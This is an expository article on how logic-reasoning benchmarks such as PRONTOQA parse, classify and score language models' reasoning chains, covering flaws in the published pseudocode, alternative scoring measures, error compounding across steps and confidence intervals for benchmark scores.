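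The researchers can also choose how much logic a problem uses, from "if … then" alone to a logic that also includes "and", "not", "or" and "for all". They used ScaleLogic to train models by reinforcement learning, and found that the number of training steps needed for 90% accuracy grew with depth *D* roughly as *D*^γ, where γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the training needed with the simplest logic and multiplied it by about six with the richest. The number of hops alone does not reflect this difference. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of difficulty that combines the number of hops with a weighted count of the logical operators in a problem.

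PROLONG mainly makes the questions larger. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) describes its 2,400 questions about generated programs in Prolog, a programming language built on facts and rules. The median question at depth 22 is about 62,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but a Prolog interpreter can verify the label of even the largest question in half a second.

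Other designers focused on the wording. To make a ProverQA problem, Qi and colleagues have a language model write a short background story about a character. The theorem prover Prover9 helps build the logical skeleton, and the language model words each formula to fit the story. The model writes a general and a specific version of each rule and keeps the general one only if it agrees with common sense. For example, "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" is absurd as a general rule, so the problem applies it only to the character, Sawyer.

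A language model can change the logic of a problem while improving its prose, an objection Zheng, Zhao and colleagues raise to ProverQA. In QMFOL, they have a model translate the English back into formulas, and they keep a problem only if a theorem prover then reaches the intended label. They also read 50 of the problems that passed and found no inconsistencies. This is good protection for a benchmark that scores only answers, but it would be weaker for one that checks steps, because a mistranslated sentence can make a step of the proof wrong without changing the label.

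A stored proof may also include more than a problem needs. Juran and colleagues found that the premises cited in ProverQA's reasoning chains always suffice for the conclusion, but that a smaller set would do in 8% of the easy problems and 54% of the hard ones. A grader who required the stored chain would penalize a model for finding the shorter argument. Their generator, PROOFPLANT, avoids patterns known to create shortcuts, then tests whether removing any planned step makes the conclusion unreachable. A separate program verifies the result. PROOFPLANT can't make every step necessary in a plain chain like Max's if the rules allow merging general statements, because every step can then be avoided.

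Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) add arithmetic in *LogiNumSynth*. A rule may set the value of one attribute to three times another minus nine, and the model must work out a number, which is much harder to guess than "True". They use a small language model to extract the steps from the model's answer, then compare these with the stored ones. But if the model reaches the right number by different steps, they count its reasoning as correct. This is a reasonable way to allow for alternative solutions, but it also accepts the lucky answers that step checking is meant to catch.

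Of these newer designs, PROOFPLANT is closest to PRONTOQA in treating a machine-checkable proof as part of the question. Most of the others are larger or have better prose, but they grade the reasoning chain less strictly or not at all.

### Fresh questions and training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues warn that it may affect early template-based datasets, including PRONTOQA. Replacing FOLIO's questions would be expensive because people would have to write new ones, but PRONTOQA's generator can produce many more automatically. Choosing and ordering five concepts from ten invented names gives 30,240 possible hierarchies, before any choice of properties, starting point or wording. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen a newly generated question word for word.

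A model may still have had a lot of practice with the format. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, further on ProofWriter. Its label accuracy on PRONTOQA rose from 80% to 92%, though the training included no PRONTOQA questions. Qi and colleagues suggest that the rise came from the similar templates of the two datasets. The model also improved on the harder ProverQA problems, but it lost 14 percentage points on FOLIO and 31 on the easiest ProverQA problems, so it had not simply become better at logic in general.

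The size of this effect varies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one round of light additional training on different datasets and then tested it on five-hop PRONTOQA questions. Training on ProofWriter raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 70.6%, and training on FOLIO raised it by almost 4 points. Training on PRONTOQA itself raised it by less than 2 points, so familiar templates gave no special advantage in this case.

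A model can also learn accidental patterns in the questions a generator produces. Juran and colleagues at first found that training on problems with many unavoidable steps improved accuracy on one outside test by 11 points. They then noticed that deep proofs in their data more often ended in a negated statement when the label was "contradiction", so a model could partly predict the label from the word "not". After they balanced the negations, they found no clear difference on any test. Generating more questions the same way would not have revealed the flaw, because the new questions would have shared it.

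Researchers now deliberately train models on generated logic problems, as with ScaleLogic, and Saparov and He proposed using PRONTOQA this way. New questions still help detect memorization. If a model does much better on the published questions than on new ones made with the same settings, it has probably memorized some of the published ones. If it does equally well on both, it may have learned to reason with rules, or only to handle questions from that generator.

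## How each reasoning step is parsed and classified

A program grades a model's reasoning chain by turning each sentence back into a formula, searching for a derivation of that formula, and comparing the result with the gold proof, the correct proof stored with the question. Saparov and He give the procedure as Algorithm 1 in their paper's appendix.

### From sentences to formulas

The program parses the context, the gold proof and the model's chain with the grammar that produced the question. It uses recursive descent, a standard technique that works through a sentence, trying the grammar's patterns until one fits.

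The parser treats "cat" and "carnivore" only as symbols. The program uses only the facts stated in the context, so it rejects "Cats are predators" unless those facts imply it.

### The search for a derivation

The program then goes through the model's sentences in order and keeps a list of the conclusions it has accepted so far. In shortened form, the main loop is:

```
accepted = empty list
for each sentence in the model's chain:
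    formula = parse(sentence)
    premises, count = search(formula)
    if the search succeeds:
        add formula to accepted
        if the gold proof contains all the premises but not formula:
            mark the sentence as misleading
the proof is correct if accepted contains the gold proof's conclusion
```

The search works backwards from the formula to statements that the program can already rely on:

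```
search(formula):
    if formula is in the context:  return formula, 1
    if formula is in accepted:     return formula, 0
    if formula says that an individual c is a G:
        for each known rule "every F is a G":
            premises, count = search("c is an F")
            if the search succeeds:
                return premises and the rule,
                       count + 1 if the rule is in the context, else count
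    if formula is a rule "every F is a G":
        if context rules form a path from F to G:
            return the rules on the path, length of the path
    return failure
```

Here "the context" has to include the starting fact from the query, such as "Fae is a cat", or no chain could begin.

Suppose the program has accepted the model's statement "Fae is a carnivore", and the model's next claim is "Fae is not herbivorous". The search finds the rule "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", which would give this conclusion if Fae were a carnivore. It then finds "Fae is a carnivore" among the accepted conclusions and stops. It returns that statement and the rule as the premises, with a count of 1.

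If the model had left out "Fae is a carnivore", the search would have gone one rule further back, to "Cats are carnivores", and ended at "Fae is a cat". The claim would still be provable, but with more premises and a higher count. The program fills such gaps where it can. If it can't derive a sentence, it leaves it off the list, so that sentence can't be used to prove later ones.

### Three dimensions and seven types

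Saparov and He classify each step along three dimensions.

*Validity* is whether the step follows from what came before. A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules the gold proofs use, which are quoting a statement from the question and applying modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it follows only with some additional rule of logic, and invalid if it doesn't follow at all.

*Atomicity* is whether the step takes exactly one application of a rule. A strictly valid step that takes more is a skip step.

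*Utility* is whether a valid step departs from the gold proof. A valid step is misleading if its premises are part of the gold proof but its conclusion is not. Saparov and He call every other valid step "correct".

Strictly valid steps can be atomic or not, and misleading or not, which gives four types. Broadly valid steps are never atomic, so they add two types, misleading and not misleading. Invalid steps are the seventh type. The table shows the paper's examples, shortened to the relevant part of each chain. The query is whether Fae is not herbivorous, and the step being classified is in bold.

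| Type | Paper's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| canonical step | strictly valid, atomic, correct | Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. **Fae is a carnivore.** |
| misleading step | strictly valid, atomic, misleading | Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a mammal. **Fae is a mammal.** |
| skip step | strictly valid, non-atomic, correct | Fae is a cat. **Fae is a carnivore.** |
| misleading skip step | strictly valid, non-atomic, misleading | Fae is a carnivore. **Fae is a mammal.** |
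| broadly valid step | broadly valid, correct | Fae is a cat. **Every cat is not herbivorous.** |
| misleading broadly valid step | broadly valid, misleading | Fae is a cat. **Every cat is a mammal.** |
| invalid step | invalid | Fae is a carnivore. **Every carnivore is a cat.** |

The skip steps in the table leave out a general rule, such as "Cats are carnivores". This counts as skipping because quoting a rule from the context is a step in PRONTOQA's proofs. A model can also skip a conclusion about the individual, for example by going from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" without stating that Fae is a carnivore.

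### Why "Cats are mammals" is not a skip step

Suppose the premises are that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are mammals. "Fae is a mammal" and "Cats are mammals" both follow and leave out the middle term "carnivore", but the first is a skip step and the second is only broadly valid.

Modus ponens starts from a statement about an individual and ends with another statement about the same individual. Two applications lead from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" and then to "Fae is a mammal". A model that writes only the last sentence has used the permitted rule twice and omitted "Fae is a carnivore".

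No number of applications to Fae will produce a statement about all cats. That takes a rule for combining two general statements:

from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and ∀x (g(x) → h(x)), conclude ∀x (f(x) → h(x))

The program checks for this rule by treating the context as a graph, where each concept or property is a point and each rule it states is an arrow from one point to another. "Cats are mammals" is broadly valid because arrows lead from "cat" to "carnivore" and from there to "mammal". No path leads back from "carnivore" to "cat", so "Every carnivore is a cat" is invalid.

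This is the only additional rule the program checks, because Saparov and He found no other kind of broadly valid step in their models' chains. Another model might produce one. For example, it might infer from "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" that no herbivorous thing is a carnivore. That inference is valid, but the program would classify it as invalid because no arrow starts at "herbivorous".

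### Alex the zumpus

InstructGPT's failed answer about Alex, a zumpus, shows how the classification works. The task was to prove whether Alex is hot or not hot, but the model concluded that Alex is feisty. The context has 17 sentences. Apart from the distractor "Every yumpus is hot", they describe a single chain of nine concepts, from most specific to most general: jompus, rompus, zumpus, tumpus, wumpus, impus, dumpus, vumpus and numpus. Each concept except numpus also has a property. The gold proof takes four hops from zumpus to dumpus and a fifth to "not hot".

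InstructGPT wrote 21 sentences and a label. The verdicts below follow from the definitions and the search procedure.

| | Sentences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex is a zumpus. | canonical: starting fact |
| 2–3 | Zumpuses are tumpuses. Alex is a tumpus. | canonical: first hop |
| 4–5 | Tumpuses are wumpuses. Alex is a wumpus. | canonical: second hop |
| 6–7 | Wumpuses are impuses. Alex is an impus. | canonical: third hop |
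| 8–9 | Every impus is a dumpus. Alex is a dumpus. | canonical: fourth hop |
| 10–11 | Dumpuses are vumpuses. Alex is a vumpus. | misleading: valid, but leaves the gold proof |
| 12–13 | Every vumpus is a numpus. Alex is a numpus. | valid, but no help |
| 14 | Numpuses are jompuses. | invalid: the context implies no such rule |
| 15 | Alex is a jompus. | invalid: relies on 14 |
| 16 | Jompuses are rompuses. | valid: in the context |
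| 17 | Alex is a rompus. | invalid: relies on 15 |
| 18 | Rompuses are zumpuses. | valid: in the context |
| 19 | Alex is a zumpus. | valid: repeats the starting fact |
| 20–21 | Zumpuses are feisty. Alex is feisty. | valid, but does not answer the query |
| | True | wrong label: the answer is "False" |

After the first nine sentences, the gold proof has only two more: "Every dumpus is not hot" and "Alex is not hot". InstructGPT instead went up two more places to numpus, the top of the line, and the context contains nothing further about numpus. The model then made up a rule connecting numpus to the bottom of the line, so after going up from jompus it arrived back at zumpus, where it had started.

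In the caption, Saparov and He mention one invalid step, presumably the invented rule. The search procedure also rejects "Alex is a jompus" and "Alex is a rompus", because neither can be derived without that rule. It accepts "Alex is a zumpus", even though the chain reaches it through faulty steps, because the question states it. The chain fails as a proof because the accepted conclusions don't include "Alex is not hot".

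Saparov's co-author He (2022) showed a shorter failure of the same kind in slides for the talk *A systematic analysis of chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*. Alex is a jompus, and the model must decide whether Alex is fruity. The model correctly reached "Alex is a numpus" but then chose "Every numpus is a dumpus" over "Every numpus is not fruity". Dumpus was the top of this line of concepts, and the model again made up a rule, "Dumpuses are impuses". Impuses appear in the context only in the distractor "Every impus is fruity", so the model finished with "Alex is fruity" and the wrong label. In both examples, the model invented a rule only after it had taken a wrong turn and run out of real rules to apply.

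The step "Alex is a numpus", in sentence 13 of the longer chain, shows an oddity in the definition of "misleading". It is as useless as the step before it, but it isn't misleading by definition because it starts from "Alex is a vumpus", which is already outside the gold proof. Saparov and He call all other valid steps correct, and this one takes a single application of modus ponens. Taken literally, their definitions would even make it canonical.

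The definition usefully separates a wrong turn from its consequences. A model that leaves the gold proof once and continues for six hops has taken only one misleading step. But the number of misleading steps doesn't measure how long the model stayed away from the gold proof, so Saparov and He separately count the steps between a misleading step and the model's return.

### Sentences outside the grammar

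The parser can only handle sentences that fit its patterns. "So Alex must be a wumpus" is correct English and follows from sentences 3 and 4, but a grammar written for sentences like "Alex is a wumpus" doesn't cover "so" or "must be". It also doesn't cover "It is a wumpus" or a sentence that gives the reason and the conclusion together.

Saparov and He mark unparseable steps as incorrect. The effect on the proof depends on where the sentence is in the chain. If InstructGPT had written "So Alex must be a wumpus" as its fifth sentence, the program would have rejected it but could still have derived "Alex is an impus", two sentences later, from the earlier "Alex is a tumpus". A canonical step would then have become a skip step. If the last sentence of a proof is unparseable, the program never finds the conclusion, and the whole proof fails.

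Arkoudas and Batzoglou separated errors of form from errors of logic in a task where models wrote formal proofs from axioms with modus ponens. Their program first tried to repair faulty syntax, and they counted a syntax error if the repair failed. Separate categories covered misapplied modus ponens, false claims that a statement was an axiom, references to steps that the proof had never introduced, and answers without any proof. This breakdown lets a reader tell whether a model reasons badly or just writes in an unexpected form.

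The problem was probably small in the original PRONTOQA experiments, because every prompt included eight solved examples in the required style. It would be much larger for recent reasoning models, whose chains of thought often include questions, second attempts and remarks about progress. Checking those chains requires a translator more flexible than a fixed grammar.

The program can also accept too much. It fills any gap that modus ponens can bridge, so it would accept the two-sentence chain "Alex is a zumpus. Alex is not hot" and classify the second sentence as a skip step. Because the program fills in the five hops itself, this classification doesn't show whether the model worked them out without writing them down or guessed.

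### Which premises count

Saparov and He's definition of "misleading" does not match their pseudocode. The definition requires a step's premises to be part of the gold proof, but a hop has two premises, a statement about an individual and a general rule. In their example, "Fae is a mammal" follows from "Fae is a carnivore", which is in the gold proof, and "Carnivores are mammals", which is not. They call this step misleading, so they must have meant only the premise about Fae.

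In the pseudocode, however, the search returns both the rule and the statement, and the test requires the gold proof to contain both. The gold proof doesn't contain "Carnivores are mammals", so the program would not mark "Fae is a mammal" as misleading.

The test as printed can never mark a strictly valid step. If the gold proof contains both premises of a hop, it also contains the conclusion, because it includes the result of applying each of its rules to the individual. The same holds for several hops in a row. A rule quoted from the context counts as its own premise, so if the gold proof contains the premise, it also contains the conclusion.

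The only valid steps that meet the test are some combinations of general rules. One is "Every cat is not herbivorous", which combines two rules from Fae's gold proof into a statement that the proof doesn't contain. But Saparov and He list this step as an example of a correct one.

One possible fix is to consider only the statements about the individual, so that a hop is misleading if it starts from a statement in the gold proof and ends at one outside it. The slides by He give a simpler definition, in which a valid step is misleading if its conclusion is not in the gold proof. The table applies all three definitions to the paper's examples.

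| | Paper's verdict | Pseudocode as printed | Statements about the individual only | He's slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fae is a mammal" | misleading | not misleading | misleading | misleading |
| "Every cat is a mammal" | misleading | not misleading | not covered | misleading |
| "Every cat is not herbivorous" | correct | misleading | not covered | misleading |
| Misleading sentences in the chain about Alex, the zumpus | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

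None of the versions matches the paper on every example. The version that uses only statements about the individual comes closest for the zumpus chain. Its extra misleading step there is "Alex is feisty", which starts from the gold statement "Alex is a zumpus".

The rule count in the printed pseudocode has a similar flaw. A comment there suggests treating a step as atomic only if its count is 1. But the search gives the starting fact a count of 1 because it belongs to the question, and the first hop adds 1 more. "Fae is a carnivore" therefore gets a count of 2 and would fail the test, even in the gold proof. On later hops, the count is 1 whether or not the model has stated the rule it applies. So "Fae is a mammal", written directly after "Fae is a carnivore", would pass as atomic, although the paper lists it as a skip step.

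The pseudocode as printed therefore can't have produced the paper's results, in which misleading steps play a large part. The released code is a better basis for repeating the analysis. The original version is in the v1 branch of the public repository, *PrOntoQA-OOD*, along with the models' outputs and a script, analyze_results.py, that reproduces the figures. The script also accepts new outputs in a documented format, so other researchers can use it to analyze other models.

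This uncertainty affects some results more than others. Under the most lenient rule, whether a proof counts as correct depends only on whether the program accepts the final conclusion, so the misleading mark has no effect. Saparov and He's main analysis of errors looks at the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. Every earlier step is in the gold proof, so a hop that leaves the gold proof at that point is misleading under both He's definition and the one that considers only the individual. A total count of misleading steps is much less reliable, as the range from zero to eight for a single chain shows.

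### When a question has several proofs

Judging a step's utility by comparing it with the gold proof works only if there is no other good proof. Suppose someone adds two sentences to the world of Max the wumpus: "Every wumpus is a lempus. Every lempus is luminous." The gold proof that Max is luminous still takes three hops, through impus and rompus, while a proof through lempus takes only two. But "Max is a lempus" is not in the gold proof, so the program would mark that step as misleading even though it leads to the shorter proof.

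The other judgments would not change. The program would still classify "Max is a lempus" as valid and atomic, and it would still accept "Max is luminous" at the end. So the chain would pass a lenient test of the whole proof but fail one that allows only canonical steps. When several proofs exist, the search also becomes less reliable, because it returns the first derivation it finds, which need not be the shortest or the one the model followed.

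PRONTOQA's linear ontologies rule out a second route like this one, but they still allow alternative proofs that combine general rules. Such a proof can include "Every cat is not herbivorous", which causes trouble because it is a useful step towards the goal but can't appear in a gold proof built with modus ponens alone.

In other datasets, checking against a single gold proof is often not enough. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, found more than one correct proof for up to 13% of the questions in the sets of facts and rules they used. ProofWriter's exact-match rule allows for this by accepting a match with any of the stored proofs. To compare ProofWriter with PRover, which did not produce intermediate conclusions, Tafjord and colleagues ignored those conclusions and matched only the facts and rules and the links between them.

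More complex problems can have many alternative derivations. In *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test reasoning about rules themselves, such as which of two reimbursement policies applies to a claim. Their program lists every derivation that has no unnecessary steps, an average of 192 per question. The average is about 5 for questions about how one policy relates to another, but 788 for questions in which one policy modifies another. They prove that the list is complete as long as the set of rules is finite and not circular.

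Nobody can produce such a list for most problems outside formal logic. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), which examines science and mathematics problems that involve images, reports that the same chain can get very different scores depending on the reference solution. Its remedy is to supply several solutions where they exist and give a high score to a chain that is close to any of them. A correct approach missing from these solutions can still score badly.

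*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks steps without a gold proof. Each of its questions has between 2 and 19 proofs. In one example, Emma can enter a vault by using a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort, and a solution can rely on any of the three. A theorem prover checks whether each step follows from the premises that the model cites for it, and then whether the premises used in the whole solution imply the conclusion. PRONTOQA identifies wrong turns by comparing steps with a gold proof. Without that comparison, *LogicGraph* accepts valid steps that don't help prove the conclusion, and it can't identify where the model should have taken a different step.

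## How step verdicts become a score for the whole chain

A reasoning chain can mix valid and invalid steps, so a grader needs a rule for combining the step verdicts into one judgment. Saparov and He count a chain as a correct proof if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, regardless of the chain's other steps. Proof accuracy is the share of chains that are correct proofs. Its four versions differ in which steps they allow on the path.

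### Four scores and five chains

Strict proof accuracy allows only canonical steps. Skip proof accuracy also allows skip steps, which leave out intermediate steps. Broad proof accuracy allows canonical steps and broadly valid ones, which need an extra rule of logic. Valid proof accuracy allows any step that is strictly or broadly valid.

Saparov and He do not say whether the broad score also allows skip steps. It probably doesn't, because in their experiments it behaved like the strict score and not like the skip score.

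Here are five possible answers to the question about Fae, the cat who is not herbivorous. Each ends with the correct label, "True".

1. Canonical proof: "Fae is a cat. Every cat is a carnivore. Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous."
2. Skipped step: "Fae is a cat. Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous."
3. Broadly valid step: "Fae is a cat. Cats are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous."
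4. Error and recovery: "Fae is a cat. Every cat is a carnivore. Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a cat. Carnivores are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous."
5. Conclusion only: "Fae is not herbivorous."

| Chain | Strict | Skip | Broad | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Canonical proof | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. Skipped step | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| 3. Broadly valid step | fail | fail | pass | pass |
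| 4. Error and recovery | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5. Conclusion only | fail | pass | fail | pass |

The fourth chain contains an invalid step, "Every carnivore is a cat", but passes under every score because its other sentences still form the complete gold proof. The strict score therefore rates a chain with a false statement above the second chain, which only leaves out an obvious rule.

The third chain fails the skip score only if the grader follows the model's own path. "Fae is not herbivorous" also follows from "Fae is a cat" in two hops, so a program that looks for any permitted path would pass the chain.

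The fifth chain contains no reasoning. It passes the skip and valid scores because the definition of a skip step allows it to rely on any number of context rules that the model never wrote down.

### Label accuracy and proof accuracy in 48 experiments

Saparov and He compared label accuracy with each of the four scores across their 48 experiments, which covered several models and kinds of question. Label accuracy agreed poorly with the strict and broad scores, better with the skip score, and best with the valid score, the most permissive of the four. They concluded that label accuracy is an appropriate measure of reasoning here, and that the valid score is the best of the four measures of proof.

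This result weakens the case for replacing label scoring with step checking. It suggests that when the label and the strict proof score disagree, the strict score is often wrong. InstructGPT left out obvious steps, as people do when they explain their reasoning, even though every solved example in its prompt was complete. On questions about real animals, it could also skip hops by using facts from its training. Strict scoring would rate such a model as a poor reasoner because it omitted these steps.

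Saparov and He's argument for the valid score is partly circular. They prefer this score because it agrees best with the labels, and they trust the labels because the labels agree with the score. Showing that both measure reasoning would require independent evidence, such as human verdicts on a sample of chains.

The comparison also uses totals for whole experiments, which can match even when the two scores differ on individual questions. Suppose a model gets 280 of 400 labels right and the program also accepts 280 of its proofs, so both scores are 70%. The two sets of 280 questions might be identical, but they could have as few as 160 in common, which would leave 120 correct answers without an accepted proof.

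### Why some of the agreement is built in

The pseudocode suggests a more basic problem. The program fills any gap that modus ponens can bridge. The gold proof's conclusion always follows from the context, so the search for a way to derive it always succeeds. The program then counts the proof as correct if that conclusion is among the sentences it has accepted.

The valid score only requires a chain to contain the correct conclusion in a form that the program can parse. It checks whether the model wrote, for example, "Fae is not herbivorous", while label accuracy checks whether it then wrote "True". A model that gets the sentence right will usually get the next word right, so the two scores are almost certain to agree.

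One failed answer in Saparov and He's paper shows how a lucky guess could raise both scores. The question is whether Polly, an impus, is angry. She is, because the rules make her a yumpus and all yumpuses are angry. InstructGPT correctly reached "Polly is a yumpus" but went on through four more concepts to "Polly is a wumpus". It then made up the rule "Wumpuses are not angry" and answered "False".

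If the model had made up "Wumpuses are angry" instead, it would have concluded "Polly is angry" and answered "True". The label would have been right, and the program would have accepted the conclusion because it follows in one hop from the earlier statement that Polly is a yumpus. The program would have marked the made-up rule invalid, but that would not have affected the result.

Saparov and He's description of their results fits this reading. They write that accuracy falls "to chance" on five-hop questions with a top-down context, where InstructGPT's valid proof accuracy was 54.5%. If the score required a real proof, chance would be close to zero, because a model can't produce five correct hops by guessing at random.

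Chains that give only a conclusion, like the fifth, were probably rare in these experiments. On five-hop questions about invented worlds, only 2.4% of steps were non-atomic. A full proof of that length has 11 sentences, so that is about one such step in every four chains. Lucky endings like the one imagined for Polly are a more realistic concern, and so are skipped steps in true worlds, where they were more common.

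All this is based on the printed pseudocode, which also doesn't match the paper's treatment of misleading steps, so the released program may be stricter. A tester could check by running the analysis script in the *PrOntoQA-OOD* repository on a file in which every output contains only the correct conclusion and label. If the script counts these outputs as correct proofs, part of the agreement comes from the scoring method itself.

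The program could close the gap with a small change, either limiting how many hops it fills in for a single sentence or using only rules the model has stated. With a limit of two hops, the second Fae chain would still pass, but a bare conclusion five hops from the starting fact would fail.

MATP, Zheng and colleagues' checker for free text, has the same gap. It tests each step against the question's premises rather than the model's earlier steps, then looks for a set of correct steps that together imply the conclusion. Under the published algorithm, a chain consisting only of the correct conclusion meets both conditions, because any statement implies itself.

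### Other ways to score a chain

Graders can also combine step verdicts without looking for a path. The table shows four common measures for two of the Fae chains and for InstructGPT's 21-sentence chain about Alex, the zumpus, which ended in the wrong answer.

| Chain | Share of valid steps | All steps valid | First invalid step | Right answer, invalid chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fae, error and recovery | 5 of 6 (83%) | no | sentence 4 | yes |
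| Fae, conclusion only | 1 of 1 (100%) | yes, if long skips count | none | no |
| Alex, the zumpus | 18 of 21 (86%) | no | sentence 14 | no, the answer is wrong |

The share of valid steps gives partial credit, which shows how close a failed attempt came. Liu and colleagues use a measure of this kind for problems that mix logic and arithmetic. One model got the wrong final number but scored 5/6 for its reasoning. Another model calculated 26,047 instead of 25,913, and a later step took the smaller of −69 and a large positive number based on that value. The result was −69 either way, so the answer was right, but the reasoning scored only 0.6.

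The share of valid steps is a misleading measure of whole proofs. In the table, Alex's failed chain scores higher than the Fae chain that contains a complete proof. Copying also inflates the score, because more than half of the sentences in a PRONTOQA proof only repeat statements from the question. On a five-hop question, a model that copied all six of these sentences correctly but got every hop wrong would score 6/11, or 55%. Counting only the conclusions of hops would avoid this inflation.

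Requiring every step to be valid makes sense when someone will rely on the intermediate results, for instance in a calculation that others will reuse. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this rule. A verifier reads the chain one step at a time and decides whether each new step follows from the problem and the steps before it. It accepts the chain if every step passes, and otherwise reports the position of the first step that fails.

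This rule penalizes harmless side remarks heavily. It also doesn't require progress towards an answer, as Balcan and colleagues point out about their own definition. A model could copy true statements from the context forever without breaking the rule, so a test of proofs also has to check that the chain ends at the right conclusion.

The position of the first error is most useful for finding out what went wrong, since later steps may be bad only because they build on a bad one. Balcan and colleagues leave the verifier's verdict undefined after the first faulty step. The position depends on what counts as an error. In Alex's chain, the first invalid sentence is number 14, but it results from a wrong turn at sentence 10, which is itself valid. Saparov and He search for the first non-canonical step, which is sentence 10.

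Finding the first error is also harder than judging steps one by one. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) reports results for language models judging steps in PRMBench, a collection of solutions with known errors. In one setting, a model judged 86% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 59% of cases.

The last measure, the share of correct answers with an invalid chain, shows how reliably a correct answer indicates correct reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, calculated it for a small model trained on generated school-mathematics problems. On 4,096 of the hardest problems, the model gave 2,376 correct answers, 750 of them with an invalid chain. That is 31.6% of the correct answers but 18.3% of all the problems, so a reader needs to know which total a percentage refers to.

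This measure also depends on how validity is defined. Puduppully and colleagues require each step to use exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes, so a step that uses the wrong quantity fails even if it happens to equal the right one. With PRONTOQA's valid score, as the pseudocode defines it, nearly every chain that states the right conclusion would count as valid, so the measure would be low whatever the model had done.

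No single number suits all of these uses. Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging answers and chains separately, with mechanical checks where possible. Readers could calculate most of these measures themselves if papers reported how many chains fall into each of the four combinations of right or wrong answer and valid or invalid chain.

### From step accuracy to chain accuracy

If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, then all *N* steps in a chain are correct with probability *p*^*N*. For a model that gets 98% of its steps right, the probability that a 20-step chain has no errors is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about one chain in three contains an error.

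| Step accuracy | 5 steps | 11 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 31% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 57% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The first two columns match the lengths of Fae's proof and of a five-hop PRONTOQA proof. Saparov and He found a similar contrast. On five-hop questions about invented worlds, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were canonical, but when the context was in top-down order, only 54.5% of its proofs counted as correct under even the most permissive score.

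By the same formula, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of making no errors. At 98% step accuracy, the chance of a flawless chain falls below one half at 35 steps. At 99%, this happens at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy can matter much more than they seem to.

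Real errors are not independent, and this can greatly change the share of flawless chains. Suppose a model writes 400 chains of 20 steps and gets 98% of the 8,000 steps right, which leaves 160 errors. If every error is in a different chain, 160 chains are faulty and only 60% are flawless. If the errors fill eight chains completely, 98% are flawless. The 67% for independent errors lies between these extremes, and a reader cannot tell from step accuracy alone where a given model falls.

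Researchers have found success rates both higher and lower than independent errors would produce. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long sequences of dependent requests to other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual tasks, so if its errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of sequences of 20. It completed 72.7%. Part of the difference arises because the grading checks only the end result and the earlier results that the end result depends on. PRONTOQA's scores are lenient in the same way, since they ignore errors in steps that aren't on the path to the conclusion.

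Other experiments suggest that one error makes the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes work by Sinha and colleagues, who gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong results into the record of earlier steps. The models' later accuracy fell. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on long repetitive tasks dropped sharply beyond a certain length, whereas independent errors would have produced a steady decline.

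Measuring first errors avoids the assumption of independence. Let *h*₁ be the share of chains that go wrong at step 1, *h*₂ the share of the remaining chains that go wrong at step 2, and so on. The share of flawless chains is then exactly

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

where *n* is the length of the chains. These rates also show where the difficulty lies. On PRONTOQA questions, for example, one can compare the rate at steps where the model has a choice of rules with the rate at steps where it only has to draw the conclusion.

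### How precise a score from 400 questions is

A score based on 400 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all the questions that the generator could produce with those settings. Saparov and He calculated a 95% confidence interval for each experiment, using a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If *p* is now the observed share of correct proofs and *n* the number of questions, the ends of the interval are

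(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The method treats the questions like independent tosses of a biased coin. That is reasonable here, because the program generated every test question and every solved example in the prompts independently.

InstructGPT's score of 54.5% is 218 correct proofs out of 400. Wilson's formula gives an interval from 49.6% to 59.3%, which includes 50%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives almost the same result for mid-range scores but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For a model that gets all 400 proofs right, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail, while Wilson's interval runs from 99.0% to 100%.

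When scores are near 50%, two experiments with 400 questions each need to differ by about 7 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Smaller tests are much less precise. Saparov and He tried a different prompting method on 100 of the five-hop questions and got 56%, with an interval from 46% to 65%, so they rightly did not treat the 1.5-point gain as an improvement. Even if all 48 intervals are calculated correctly, one should expect two or three to miss the true value.

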